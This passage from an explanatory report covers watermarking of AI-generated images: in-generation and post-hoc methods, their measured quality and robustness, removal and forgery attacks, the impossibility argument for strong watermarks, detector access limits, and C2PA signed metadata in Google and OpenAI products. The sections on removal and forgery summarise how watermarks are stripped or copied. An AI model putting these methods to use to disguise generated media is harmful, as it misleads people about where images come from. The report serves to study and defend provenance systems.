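2. It encrypts the result with a stream cipher, so the bits look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.
3. It draws the starting noise at random, but each encrypted bit decides whether the number in that position is positive or negative.

The detector inverts the image, reads the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit. Even if inversion got 30% of the signs wrong, the vote would get any given bit wrong less than one time in a thousand, provided the errors were independent.

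Yang and colleagues call the method "performance-lossless". They argue that anyone who could tell marked images from unmarked ones could also tell the cipher's output from random bits, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024), Gunn, Zhao and Song objected that the proof covers only a single image. If a company keeps using the same key and payload, the encrypted bits never change, so every picture starts from the same pattern of signs. When they asked for a rose breaking through ice, the flower appeared in the same place every time. Across ten prompts, a measure of how much pictures from the same prompt differ fell from about 0.76 to 0.65. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) similarly argues that preserving the generator's behaviour on average over all possible messages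 doesn't help a user whose message is always the same.

Gunn and colleagues instead give each picture a new pattern of signs from a pseudorandom code, an idea introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). The key lists thousands of small groups of positions (three per group in most of their experiments) and specifies whether each group should contain an odd or even number of minus signs. The software picks a random pattern that satisfies nearly all of these rules. An unmarked image satisfies only about half of them, so the detector can recognise a marked one even when inversion gets many signs wrong.

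A watermark is called undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones noticeably better than by guessing, even after requesting many images. Such a watermark can't lower image quality on any measure that a computer can calculate efficiently, because the drop would reveal the watermark.

This guarantee depends on the assumption that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. The problem is to find a hidden rule from many examples, each showing only whether a certain sum is odd or even, when some of the examples are wrong. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would solve it quickly. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still cites this assumption as the basis for pseudorandom codes.

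The guarantee of undetectability is weaker in practice. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that groups of three positions don't ensure undetectability against a determined opponent. Groups of seven would be safer but would make the watermark less robust. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found that the guarantee falls short at every practical setting they analysed, at least when the key for adding the watermark is public.

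Newer methods address some of Gaussian Shading's weaknesses. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) uses a pseudorandom code to carry a 32-bit seed that varies the encryption, so a company can use one key for many different pictures. *GaussMarker* (2025) makes starting-noise watermarks more robust to rotation and cropping without retraining the generator.

### Whether these watermarks affect image quality

Researchers can't measure a watermark's damage pixel by pixel when there is no unmarked original. They usually compare two sets of images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the sets differ in the features that a neural network extracts. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. The scores depend on the number and choice of images, so they are comparable only within one test.

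Gunn and colleagues compared images made from COCO captions with real photographs, and images made from a set of Stable Diffusion prompts with the generator's unmarked images.

| Watermark | FID, against photographs | FID, against unmarked generated images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 63.5 |
| DwtDct (older post-hoc method) | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| StegaStamp (post-hoc) | 79.9 | 66.9 |
| Tree-Ring | 77.3 | 68.7 |
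| Gaussian Shading, one key | 77.9 | 69.9 |
| Pseudorandom code | 76.6 | 63.7 |

The pseudorandom code had almost no effect on FID, but neither did DwtDct, so building a watermark into generation isn't the only way to preserve quality. The pseudorandom code was more robust than DwtDct, however. The researchers also trained an image classifier on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 unmarked images for each method. On new images, it could not detect the pseudorandom code better than by guessing, but it learned to recognise every other watermark tested.

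Later results agree with the earlier ones about the pseudorandom code but are less clear about the older methods. *Reject and Report* (2026) measured an FID of 25.66 for the code and 25.60 for Gaussian Shading++, against 25.69 for unmarked images. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) found that Tree-Ring and the original Gaussian Shading changed FID by less than 0.2%, whereas the earlier comparison with photographs found changes of 1.2% and 2.0%. Comparing generated images with photographs is an insensitive test, because they differ in many ways unrelated to the watermark. FID also measures variety poorly, so these small changes don't rule out the repetition that Gunn and colleagues saw.

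### Training the watermark into the generator

*The Stable Signature* changes the decoder rather than the starting noise. It first trains a post-hoc encoder and an extractor, much as in HiDDeN, then discards the encoder. It then fixes a 48-bit payload and retrains the generator's decoder until the extractor can read that payload in every picture, while a second term in the loss keeps the pictures close to the originals. The retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 images.

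After a company retrains the decoder, every generated picture carries the payload, and adding it takes no extra time. At a calculated false positive rate of one in a billion, the detector found the watermark in 99% of unedited images and 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area. To identify users this way, a company has to retrain a separate decoder for each one.

*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids retraining. At each generation step, the software calculates how to change the emerging picture so that an existing post-hoc decoder will read the right payload. This can turn any post-hoc watermark with a suitable decoder into one added during generation.

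In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) returned to retraining the decoder and found that it learns a watermark much more easily if the watermark was designed for the latent space. When they trained a decoder only to reproduce pictures with an ordinary pixel watermark, the extractor recovered 51% of the bits, which is close to guessing, compared with 94% for a latent watermark.

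They also trained the latent watermark into the diffusion model itself. The table compares three 64-bit watermarks: their best decoder version, the diffusion model version, and a post-hoc watermark trained in the same way. Unmarked images had an FID of 10.66.

| Watermark | FID | Bits correct, average over edits | Bits correct, combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, in the pixels | 10.84 | 97.8% | 97.3% |
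| Trained into the decoder | 11.48 | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| Trained into the diffusion model | 10.90 | 94.8% | 83.4% |

The post-hoc watermark did best on all three measures. The lowest figure, 83.4%, is still about 53 of 64 bits. An unmarked image would match that many by chance about once in 20 million checks if its bits were random. But many images fall below the average, and a strict threshold would miss some of them.

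### Models that build an image token by token

An autoregressive generator builds a picture from visual tokens, numbers that each stand for a kind of small patch. One model in this research makes a small picture from 256 tokens, choosing each from a vocabulary of 16,384. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A second network, the detokenizer, then turns the tokens into pixels. This process has no array of starting noise to recover, but a watermark can influence each random pick.

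*Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for watermarking text. Before the model picks each image token, the software uses a secret key, and usually the previous token, to label a quarter of the vocabulary "green" and makes those tokens more likely. The detector turns the finished picture back into tokens and counts the green ones. In an unmarked picture, about 64 of the 255 tokens it can check would be green. About four in ten million unmarked pictures would have 100 or more by chance.

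This works well for text because converting the text back into tokens recovers 99.5% of the original ones. For images, the same step recovered only 66%, which fell to 31% after strong JPEG compression and to 1% after a mirror flip. Jovanović and colleagues therefore retrained the detokenizer and a copy of the network that turns images into tokens, to recover more of the original tokens. They did not change the generator.

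Across three models and all versions of the method, the detector found 97% to 100% of unedited images at a false positive rate of 1%. A 1% false positive rate is far too high for a platform that checks every upload, and retraining helped mainly at stricter thresholds and after edits. On one model, retraining with edited images raised the average detection rate from 26% to 92% for images altered by changes such as blurring and compression. Watermarking did not worsen image quality as measured by FID, which was 16.7 for unmarked images.

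Flips, rotations and crops still erased the watermark. The team therefore added a faint post-hoc watermark to each quarter of the picture, from which the detector can work out how someone moved or cropped it. Detection after these geometric edits rose from 1% to 82%, but it fell from 92% to 83% after the other changes, and FID rose to 17.3. Watermark Anything, a purely post-hoc method, detected 98% after geometric edits and 89% after the other changes. An advantage of the token method is that a detector can combine evidence from text and pictures that the same model produced, for example in an online article.

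Other teams have extended this approach. *ClusterMark* (2025) groups similar tokens and labels whole groups green, so misreading a token as a similar one does less damage. *UniMark* (2026) adds a payload without retraining the generator. *BitMark* (2025) watermarks images from Infinity, a generator that predicts individual bits instead of whole tokens. However, *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2026) found that current watermarks of these kinds are vulnerable to either removal or forgery, depending on the method.

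### Compared with post-hoc watermarks

The table summarises the practical differences between the methods described so far.

| | Post-hoc | Starting noise | Trained into the generator | Token choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Up to 1,024 bits | None for Tree-Ring, 256 for Gaussian Shading, 512 for the pseudorandom code | 48 or 64 bits, the same for every image from one copy | Often none |
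| Extra work per image | One pass through an encoder | Very little | None | Little |
| Work per check | One pass through a decoder | Inversion with the generator | One pass through an extractor | Converting the picture to tokens |
| Adding it to a product | Works with any generator | Change how the software draws the noise | Retrain part of each generator | Change how the software picks tokens, usually with some retraining |

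The pseudorandom code could carry 2,500 bits if nobody altered the image, but Gunn and colleagues used 512 bits in their robustness tests.

Inversion is slow, which is a serious obstacle for starting-noise methods. In the *Reject and Report* tests, it took 19 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, while generating the picture took 3 seconds. A platform that checked 100 million uploads a day this way would need about 22,000 of these processors running constantly. The detector also needs the generator's own networks, so checking for images from ten companies could mean ten inversions per upload. Starting-noise watermarks are more practical when someone has a particular reason to check an image, such as a complaint.

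A watermark that is undetectable without the key also prevents people who lack the key from checking a picture themselves. Gunn and colleagues suggest giving the key only to large platforms such as Meta and X, so that the platforms could filter disinformation without exposing people's private use of AI. Everyone else would have to rely on the platforms to tell them whether a picture is watermarked.

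Rebuffi and colleagues say that industry prefers post-hoc watermarking. For a company that runs several generators on its own computers, the flexibility of post-hoc methods probably outweighs the small time savings of in-generation methods.

### Models that anyone can download

Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip a post-hoc encoder, and can just as easily start from ordinary noise or pick tokens without favouring the green ones. If they run the model with standard software, only a watermark trained into the weights remains.

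How a watermark can be removed depends on where the developer puts it. Rebuffi and colleagues found that a watermark in the decoder survives changes to the diffusion model but is lost if the user installs a different decoder. A watermark in the diffusion model survives changes to the decoder, but further training with LoRA, a popular method that needs little compute, can erase it. They therefore recommend putting the watermark in the diffusion model if an unmarked decoder is already public, and in the decoder if people are likely to keep training the diffusion model.

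People who hold the weights can often remove such a watermark, and ordinary further training can weaken it by accident.

The clearest measurements of this weakening come from text models. *OpenStamp* (2026) compared four watermarks in the weights of a language model and found that all weakened during further training, though its own method remained the easiest to detect. *OpenMarkX* (2025) also puts its watermark in the weights before release. At a false positive rate of 5%, its detector caught 70% of outputs after 300 steps of further training and 37% after 1,500, compared with at most 48% and 23% for the alternatives. A detection rate of 37% is too low to label a single output reliably. It could still show which model someone used to produce a large batch, because about 37 in every 100 outputs would trigger the detector, instead of the five expected from unwatermarked text.

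In tests by BitMark's developers, other image generators trained on marked pictures produced pictures that carried the watermark too. A developer could use this to keep AI-generated images out of its training data, or to find out whether someone had trained a model on its generator's output.

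## How watermarks are removed or forged

A watermark that survives cropping and compression can still fail against someone trying to defeat it. An attacker can choose the changes that damage the watermark most, and try again if the first attempt doesn't work.

### What attackers want and what they know

Gowal and colleagues classify attackers by their goals, their access to the watermarking system and their computing power. The two main goals are removal, which means altering a marked image so the detector no longer finds the mark, and forgery, which means making the detector find a mark in an image the watermark's owner never marked. Someone might remove a watermark to pass off a generated picture as a photograph, or to claim another person's picture as their own.

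Others may want to read or change the payload. If it contains a user number, changing it could make an abusive picture appear to come from someone else's account. Payloads are also more fragile than the watermark as a whole. After the strongest combinations of ordinary edits, Google's detector still found SynthID-O in 98% of images but recovered only 89% of the payload's bits. With about 14 of the 136 bits wrong in an average image, a company might know that its generator made a picture but not which user asked for it.

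How hard any of this is depends on what the attacker has.

| What the attacker has | Who could have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Marked images only | Anyone who uses the generator | Changing an image without knowing whether the mark is gone |
| The detector's answers | Anyone who can use the detector | Finding out whether a change worked |
| The same images with and without the mark | Customers of a watermarking service | Studying the mark separately from the picture |
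| The watermarking networks | Anyone, if the developer publishes them | Unlimited testing in private |
| The secret key, if there is one | Insiders and thieves | Reading or forging marks |

An attacker's access depends largely on how a company offers the watermark. Google reveals the least when it runs both the encoder and the detector itself. If it offers watermarking as a service, its customers can compare images before and after marking. If it published the networks, watermarks would be so easy to remove that Gowal and colleagues consider forgery the more important threat to defend against in that case.

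SynthID's developers aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive for people without inside access, but they don't expect perfect security. During development, they test against attackers who know more than real ones probably would, which leaves some margin for error.

### Why forgery matters

Suppose a bystander photographs a police officer hitting a protester. If someone adds a forged watermark to the photograph, a detector will report that AI was involved, and the officer can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

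A forged watermark can mislead people more than a missing one, because a detected watermark looks much more like proof of where a picture came from. Many generators add no watermark, so a careful checker won't assume that an unmarked picture is genuine.

The false positive rates that developers publish don't account for forgery, because they are measured on untampered photographs. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 disputed pictures, of which 100 are generated and marked. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about one of the 900 genuine photographs, so about 1% of its positive results would be wrong. If someone had forged the watermark in 20 of those photographs, that share would rise to about 17%.

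Detectors can be wrong even when nobody has forged a watermark. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The phrase "made or edited" also covers anything from a fully generated image to a small edit. A photographer who erases a lamp post with an AI tool may end up with a marked file, even though the event in the picture happened.

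The software around a detector can also fail. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) describes a fault in Google's Gemini app, which reported the first file's result for every file in a conversation. A user who checked a generated picture and then a real photograph could have seen both reported as AI-generated. Google said on July 16 that it had fixed the fault.

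### Types of removal

Ordinary edits are the simplest way to remove a watermark, and many of these removals are accidental. For example, someone might crop a picture to fit a profile page, add a filter and send it through an app that compresses it. Developers can prepare for these edits by simulating them during training.

Someone can also remove a watermark by having a second AI model re-create the picture. The new version shows much the same scene, but the model redraws the fine detail, where many watermarks are. People who edit a picture with AI can remove its watermark by accident, because the editing model often redraws more than the part they wanted to change.

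Other removal attacks rely on a detector. An attacker who can run the detector on each altered copy learns which changes weaken the watermark and can use this to plan the next attempt. A score helps the attacker more than a yes-or-no answer, because it shows how close a failed attempt came. Attackers without access to the real detector sometimes train a substitute, since changes that fool one neural network often fool another.

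Forgers can use a detector's outputs too, or try to copy a watermark from a marked image to an unmarked one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, cites an audit of watermarks for autoregressive generators in which attackers needed only one marked image, and no access to the model or its keys, to remove or imitate the watermark.

The review also treats a watermark's ability to survive compression, changes to the picture's content, and re-creation of the picture as three separate properties. A watermark that does very well on one may do badly on another, so a claim that a watermark is "robust" means little unless it specifies which changes the watermark survives.

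### What tests have found

Any test of watermark removal has to measure image quality as well as detection, since painting an image black would remove any watermark. WAVES, a 2024 benchmark, therefore compared how often detectors still found a watermark with how much the image had deteriorated. It tested StegaStamp, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring against ordinary edits, re-creation of the image and deliberate attacks. StegaStamp was the most robust but left visible artefacts. The other two were each highly vulnerable to at least one kind of attack.

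Later that year, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a competition to remove watermarks while preserving image quality. The winning team reported removing 95.7% of them with negligible damage to the pictures.

*Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (2025) tested 11 watermarks against seven AI editing methods of four kinds: re-creating the picture, changing all of it according to a written instruction, changing a selected area, and turning it into a video. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, most of the watermarks were no longer detectable after the edits. StegaStamp and MBRS watermarks survived in some cases, but adding them had reduced image quality.

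To find out why the watermarks failed, the researchers added broad, medium and fine patterns to 1,000 images and edited the images with AI. The broad patterns mostly survived, while the medium and fine ones tended to disappear. The researchers suggest that image generators learn to get a picture's overall layout right but reproduce small details less accurately. JPEG compression affected the patterns differently than AI editing did, which helps explain why training a watermark to survive compression doesn't protect it from AI editing.

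Blurring had a similar effect to AI editing and takes far less computation, so the researchers used blurred images to train their own watermark, VINE, which learned to put its signal in the broader patterns. A signal there is usually easier to see, so the researchers built the encoder from an image generator, which blends the signal into the picture better. They report that VINE survived AI editing better than the other 11 watermarks and had better image quality. But they designed the benchmark themselves and chose the blurring after studying several of the editing methods in it, so VINE may do less well against newer editors.

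SynthID-O's 99.7% detection rate, reported earlier, was for ordinary edits. Google limited the strength of each edit so that people still judged the picture to be in reasonable condition. The team says it also made SynthID robust against some readily available re-creation models, which it describes as weak, but the results don't include detection rates against these models or against attacks guided by the detector.

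Evidence from outside Google is mixed. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported removing SynthID from 79% of the images they tested, a figure that Google disputed. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) was more favourable but concluded that the watermark doesn't solve the problem of AI misinformation.

A SynthID watermark has also survived ordinary sharing online. In July 2026, a fabricated image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread while he was largely out of public view after a stay in hospital. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark was still detectable after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared it on several platforms. This is one case, and nobody would have noticed a similar hoax whose watermark had disappeared.

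### An argument that removal is always possible

All of these tests concern particular watermarks, so a better one might do well on them. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can resist every attacker. They call a watermark "strong" if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering quality. A "weak" one has to withstand only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under three conditions:

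1. The attacker can judge whether a changed picture is at least as good a response to the original prompt as the marked one.
2. The attacker can make small random changes, a reasonable share of which preserve that quality.
3. A long enough series of such changes can lead from the marked picture to any other picture of equal quality, in a practical number of steps.

In the proof, an attacker repeatedly makes small random changes to a watermarked picture, keeping only those that preserve its quality. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the original picture or, therefore, on the secret key that determined the watermark.

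The detector's false positive rate completes the argument. Suppose that for any picture chosen without regard to the key, the detector reports a watermark with probability *f*. The attacker's final picture is such a picture, so:

chance that the watermark is gone ≥ 1 − *f*

A useful detector needs a very low *f*, the share of unmarked pictures it flags. If *f* is one in a million, the attacker succeeds almost every time. The company could protect the watermark only by raising *f* to a large share, which would make the detector's results useless.

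The attacker doesn't need the key, the generator or the name of the watermarking method, so keeping these secret doesn't prevent the attack. The theorem covers both post-hoc and in-generation watermarks. A watermark can avoid this result only if it fails to meet one of the theorem's three conditions.

#### Can an attacker judge quality?

Zhang and colleagues argue that judging a picture is easier than making one, so a model that can produce good pictures should also be able to recognise them. In 2023, they noted that asking a model for a rating worked for text but not yet for images. Multimodal models have improved greatly since then, and an attacker can also judge the picture by eye.

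However, the proof requires the judge to be right every time. If the judge wrongly accepts one harmful change in every 100 steps, a picture will have about ten new flaws after 1,000 steps. A person would catch many of these flaws but might not want to inspect 1,000 pictures.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tested this condition on watermarked text and found that the best automated judges agreed with people about quality only 77% of the time. Judges of image quality could do better or worse, but the result shows why a perfect judge is a lot to assume.

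#### Can small changes preserve quality?

This is the easiest condition to accept for pictures. Slightly altering the colour of a few leaves doesn't make a forest scene worse. Not every change has to preserve quality, because the attacker discards the ones that don't.

Zhang and colleagues point out that watermarking also depends on a prompt having more than one acceptable answer. If there is only one, an attacker has no alternative to switch to, but the company can't embed a watermark either. They expect more capable models to help attackers, partly because those models will be better judges and partly because they will be able to satisfy more demanding prompts, which leave less room for a watermark.

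#### Do the changes eventually reach every good picture?

This condition is the most doubtful. If the prompt asks for a cat on a sofa, a picture with a black cat on the left and another with a ginger cat on the right could be equally good. Changing one into the other in small steps might have to produce pictures of half a cat, which the judge would reject. The good pictures would then form separate groups, and an attacker might never leave the group where they started.

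Even if a series of changes can remove a watermark, it may have to be extremely long. In the text experiments in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, every passage still had traces of its starting point after hundreds of changes. The method removed the watermark only 26% of the time, or 10% when counting only results that people judged to still be good.

Zhang and colleagues had better results in their own experiments on three text watermarks. The average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the common cut-off of 1.645. Two of those averages are close to the cut-off, so individual texts could still have scored above it. GPT-4 slightly preferred the original texts, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but that comparison included only texts whose watermarks were successfully removed. The researchers also removed two image watermarks, Stable Signature and an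 older open-source method, with what they describe as minor loss of quality.

If the third condition fails, the proof no longer applies, but the watermark isn't necessarily secure. The attacker needs to reach only one good picture without a detectable watermark, not every good picture. Re-creation can do this in a single large step instead of a random walk, and it defeated most of the watermarks in the 2025 benchmark.

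#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't establish how much work removal takes. If a walk needs 2,000 successful changes and one in four changes preserves quality, the attacker has to make and judge about 8,000 pictures. At one second each, that takes more than two hours. A state agency with one important fake could easily spend that long on it, but someone who posts thousands of fakes a day might not be able to spend that long on each.

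It also counts an attack as successful even if the attacker ends up with a different picture, as long as that picture satisfies the prompt equally well. That could be enough for someone who wants any convincing photograph of a flood, but not for someone who wants to steal a particular illustration or keep the exact face in a fake portrait.

Most people who share pictures aren't trying to remove watermarks, so a weak one can work well for them. Zhang and colleagues say that weak watermarks can help keep AI-generated material out of training data, trace an exact image and make misinformation more expensive to produce. Their theorem covers only removal, so it doesn't rule out a watermark that nobody can forge.

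### How companies can defend a watermark

#### Limiting access to the detector

Each answer from a detector can help an attacker, so companies limit how many checks people can run. In March 2026, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, people had to sign in to check images in the Gemini app. Requiring sign-in lets a company count the checks from each account. With a limit of 50 checks a day, an attack that required 10,000 checks would take one account 200 days.

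The same attack would take one day with 200 accounts. A company can look for such an attack by comparing uploads, because an attacker usually submits many slightly different copies of one picture. It can also return "yes", "no" or "uncertain" instead of a score.

Such limits became more important in October 2026, when Google released its detector worldwide (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) instead presents a watermark designed to resist attackers who can submit images in batches. Such a proof doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues if it assumes limits on the attacker, such as a cap on how much the picture may change.

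Companies can update a detector when they discover a new attack, but they can't change the watermarks in images already online. Gowal and colleagues therefore prioritize weaknesses that only a new encoder could fix.

#### Secret keys

A secret key makes it harder to produce a watermark from scratch. It doesn't stop someone from removing a watermark or from copying an existing one, which they can do without understanding it.

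If a company uses one key for all its watermarks and that key leaks, anyone who has it can forge watermarks that look as if the company added them years ago. Separate keys for different customers or periods would limit the damage, but the detector would have to try more keys, which takes longer and makes it more likely that an unmarked image will match one by chance.

#### Tying the watermark to the picture

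A company can make the watermark depend on the picture it is in to prevent copying. Google trains SynthID so that a watermark taken from one picture is unlikely to work in another. Varying the pattern between similar pictures also makes the pattern harder for an attacker to predict.

These defences have to tolerate ordinary edits. A watermark that depends on every pixel would fail when someone compressed the file, while one that depends only on a rough description, such as "man at a podium", could still work if someone copied it into another picture of a man at a podium. The designer has to decide how different two pictures can be before the watermark stops working.

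Research on countering watermark forgery is recent. *TetherMark* proposes a way to detect watermarks transplanted from another image. *Reject and Report* presents an undetectable watermark designed to make forgery evident, which could help a photographer show that someone tampered with a picture. Both appeared in November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to look for weaknesses.

#### Stored fingerprints

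Gowal and colleagues recommend guarding against forgery by storing a fingerprint of every picture a company generates and accepting a watermark as genuine only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. Their fingerprints are lists of numbers from a neural network and serve much the same purpose as the perceptual hashes described earlier. If someone forged a watermark in the photograph of the police officer, the detector would find the watermark but no matching fingerprint.

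Fingerprint matching is difficult at OpenAI's scale because its users make about 208 billion pictures a year at the current rate. Even if two unrelated pictures had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching, a search through one year's fingerprints would return a false match about 19% of the time. If the watermark's payload contained an identifying number for each image, OpenAI could compare the picture with just one stored fingerprint, and a false match would be very unlikely.

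Storing fingerprints costs money and raises privacy questions, so Gowal and colleagues expect companies to delete them after a set time. After that, the check could not tell a forged watermark from a genuine old one, because neither would have a stored fingerprint. Heavy editing can also prevent a match. If the detector finds the watermark in 98% of edited pictures and 95% of those still match their fingerprints, the combined check confirms about 93% of the edited pictures.

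#### Several signals together

The signature on signed metadata is hard to forge, but many apps remove metadata from uploaded files. A watermark stays in the pixels, though an attacker may be able to copy it. When the watermark and metadata agree, they are therefore stronger evidence than either one alone.

A picture's provenance record and watermark can also conflict. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines pictures where the two indicate different origins. It would be more honest for a checking tool to show both signals and call the result uncertain than to report only the one it reads first. In the opinion piece *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) warns that watermarks and detectors can give people false confidence in content marked as genuine. Showing only a green tick would make that problem worse.

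### Why public checking conflicts with secrecy

A watermark is most useful if anyone can check it. A journalist may not want to upload a confidential photograph to Google, and a court may want to examine how the detector works. Both would prefer a detector they could run on their own computers.

But publishing the detector gives it to attackers, who could then run as many tests as they liked without anyone noticing. In many post-hoc systems, they could also use the internal calculations of the detector's neural network to find which small changes to an image would most affect the result.

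Digital signatures solve a similar problem for ordinary files. The signer creates a signature with a private key, and everyone else can check it with a public key that doesn't let them create new ones. The signature normally covers the exact contents of a file, so changing one pixel of an image makes it invalid. A public watermark would need a signature that stayed valid after someone compressed or cropped the image but became invalid if they moved the signature to another image.

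Fairoze and colleagues, including members of the SynthID project, concluded in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) that such a watermark is possible in theory, but that some of its parts were beyond the neural networks of the time. One requirement is a way to describe a picture so that the description stays the same after every ordinary edit, yet is so precise that an attacker can't find a different picture that matches it.

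As a compromise, Google lets the public query its detector but keeps the detector on its own computers. This limits what attackers can learn, but people who dispute a result, like the politicians' offices in Full Fact's investigation, can't run the detector themselves to find out what went wrong.

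## Signed metadata, public detectors and labelling laws

Checking an image for a watermark usually means sending it to the company that runs the detector. Metadata that follows the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) avoids this because it uses ordinary digital signatures, which anyone can verify on their own computer with free software. The coalition includes news organisations, camera makers, online platforms and AI companies. Many products show the metadata to users as Content Credentials.

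### How a signed record works

Software that creates or edits an image adds the record in three steps:

1. It writes statements about the image, such as which tool made it, when, and whether the tool used AI. If the image comes from an earlier file with its own record, the software can include that record too.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file, skipping the space set aside for the record, and writes the hash into the record.
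3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate, which names the key's owner and contains the matching public key.

A checking program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature with the public key, and traces the certificate back to an authority on a trusted list. The hash won't match if someone has retouched the picture, and the signature check will fail if someone has changed the date in the record. A stranger could sign a new record with a self-made certificate in OpenAI's name, but it wouldn't trace back to a trusted authority.

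A sample result in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, includes a provenance record with the state "trusted". The record lists OpenAI as the issuer, gpt-image as the model, and 18:34 on 27 July 2026 as the time of generation. The result separately lists the SynthID watermark as not detected, so a developer can see that the two checks differ.

A trusted signature proves that the owner of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the record is true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its C2PA service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign a picture it hadn't taken. The signatures were mathematically valid, but people could no longer rely on what the camera had signed.

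Even an accurate record can accompany a misleading post. Someone could post a signed photograph of a 2024 flood and claim that it shows yesterday's storm. A reader who checked the date in the record could notice the mismatch, but software that checked only the signature would find nothing wrong. OpenAI warns that its checking tool doesn't confirm that content is accurate, unedited, legally owned or in the right context, and doesn't identify who created it.

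### Why the record often disappears

Taking a screenshot of a picture loses its signed metadata, because the phone copies only the colours on the screen into a new file. Converting a picture to another format can also drop the metadata if the software doesn't support it.

Social networks usually shrink and recompress uploads, and many delete metadata, partly because it can reveal where someone took a photograph. To preserve a file's C2PA record, a platform would have to write and sign a new record that describes the compression and includes the old one, because the old record's hash would no longer match the recompressed file.

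A watermark can help recover a record when a picture has lost its metadata. The company stores the record in a database and puts its number in the watermark's payload, so a checker can read the number and look up the record. Because the file has changed, its hash no longer matches the original, and the checker needs to compare the picture with a stored thumbnail or perceptual hash instead. Without this comparison, the checker would accept the wrong record if the watermark had been copied from another picture.

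This works only if the company keeps the database and the payload is still readable. A simpler watermark that identifies only the company does not give the checker the date or the editing history.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to generated images since 2024. On 19 May 2026 it announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API would also carry a SynthID watermark. OpenAI uses both because metadata holds more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company extended SynthID to audio in July.

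OpenAI's public checker looks for both signals in files made with the company's own tools. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because the picture may be older than the watermark, come from a product that doesn't add one, or have lost both signals through editing.

According to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), Google's SynthID Detector has been open to the public since 7 October 2026 and covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple due to follow. People already make more than a million checks a day through Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app.

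Rijo reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) that Google had marked more than 100 billion items by May and has now marked more than 180 billion. If the actual totals are close to these figures, Google marked about 570 million items a day in between, or more than 500 for every check. Nobody will check most marked pictures by hand, so their marks matter mainly if platforms read them automatically.

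The public detector can't do that job because its terms ban bulk checks by software and each user has a daily limit. These limits hinder attackers, as described earlier, but they also stop a newsroom from scanning thousands of election posts. Google deletes uploads after returning a result but keeps a fingerprint of each one for 24 hours. OpenAI offers an API for automated checks and lets organisations apply for higher limits, but the API detects only OpenAI's signals.

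Google warns on its page, "This is not a general AI detector." Rijo cites Google's advice to upload the best available copy and collect other evidence before deciding.

### Visible marks

A visible mark, such as a logo in the corner, lets viewers see that a picture came from an AI tool without using a detector. However, cropping can remove the mark, and it can spoil an illustration for a client. In August 2026 Google began letting users remove visible marks from its AI content while keeping SynthID in place, as Bonk reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (2026). OpenAI adds a visible mark only if the user asks for one.

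Both companies have therefore left it to others to tell ordinary viewers where an image came from. Someone scrolling past a fake photograph of an explosion is unlikely to save it, sign in to Google's detector and upload it, so they will probably learn its origin only if the platform reads the hidden mark and labels the post.

### Whether platforms show the signals

Tests suggest that platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description, where few people would look. The publication Indicator tested 516 posts with AI-generated content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube that year, and found that the platforms correctly labelled only about 30%.

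Both tests are more than a year old and predate the European and Californian laws described below, so the platforms may have improved. The *Post* tested only one video, but its result shows that platforms may not tell viewers about a record attached to a video.

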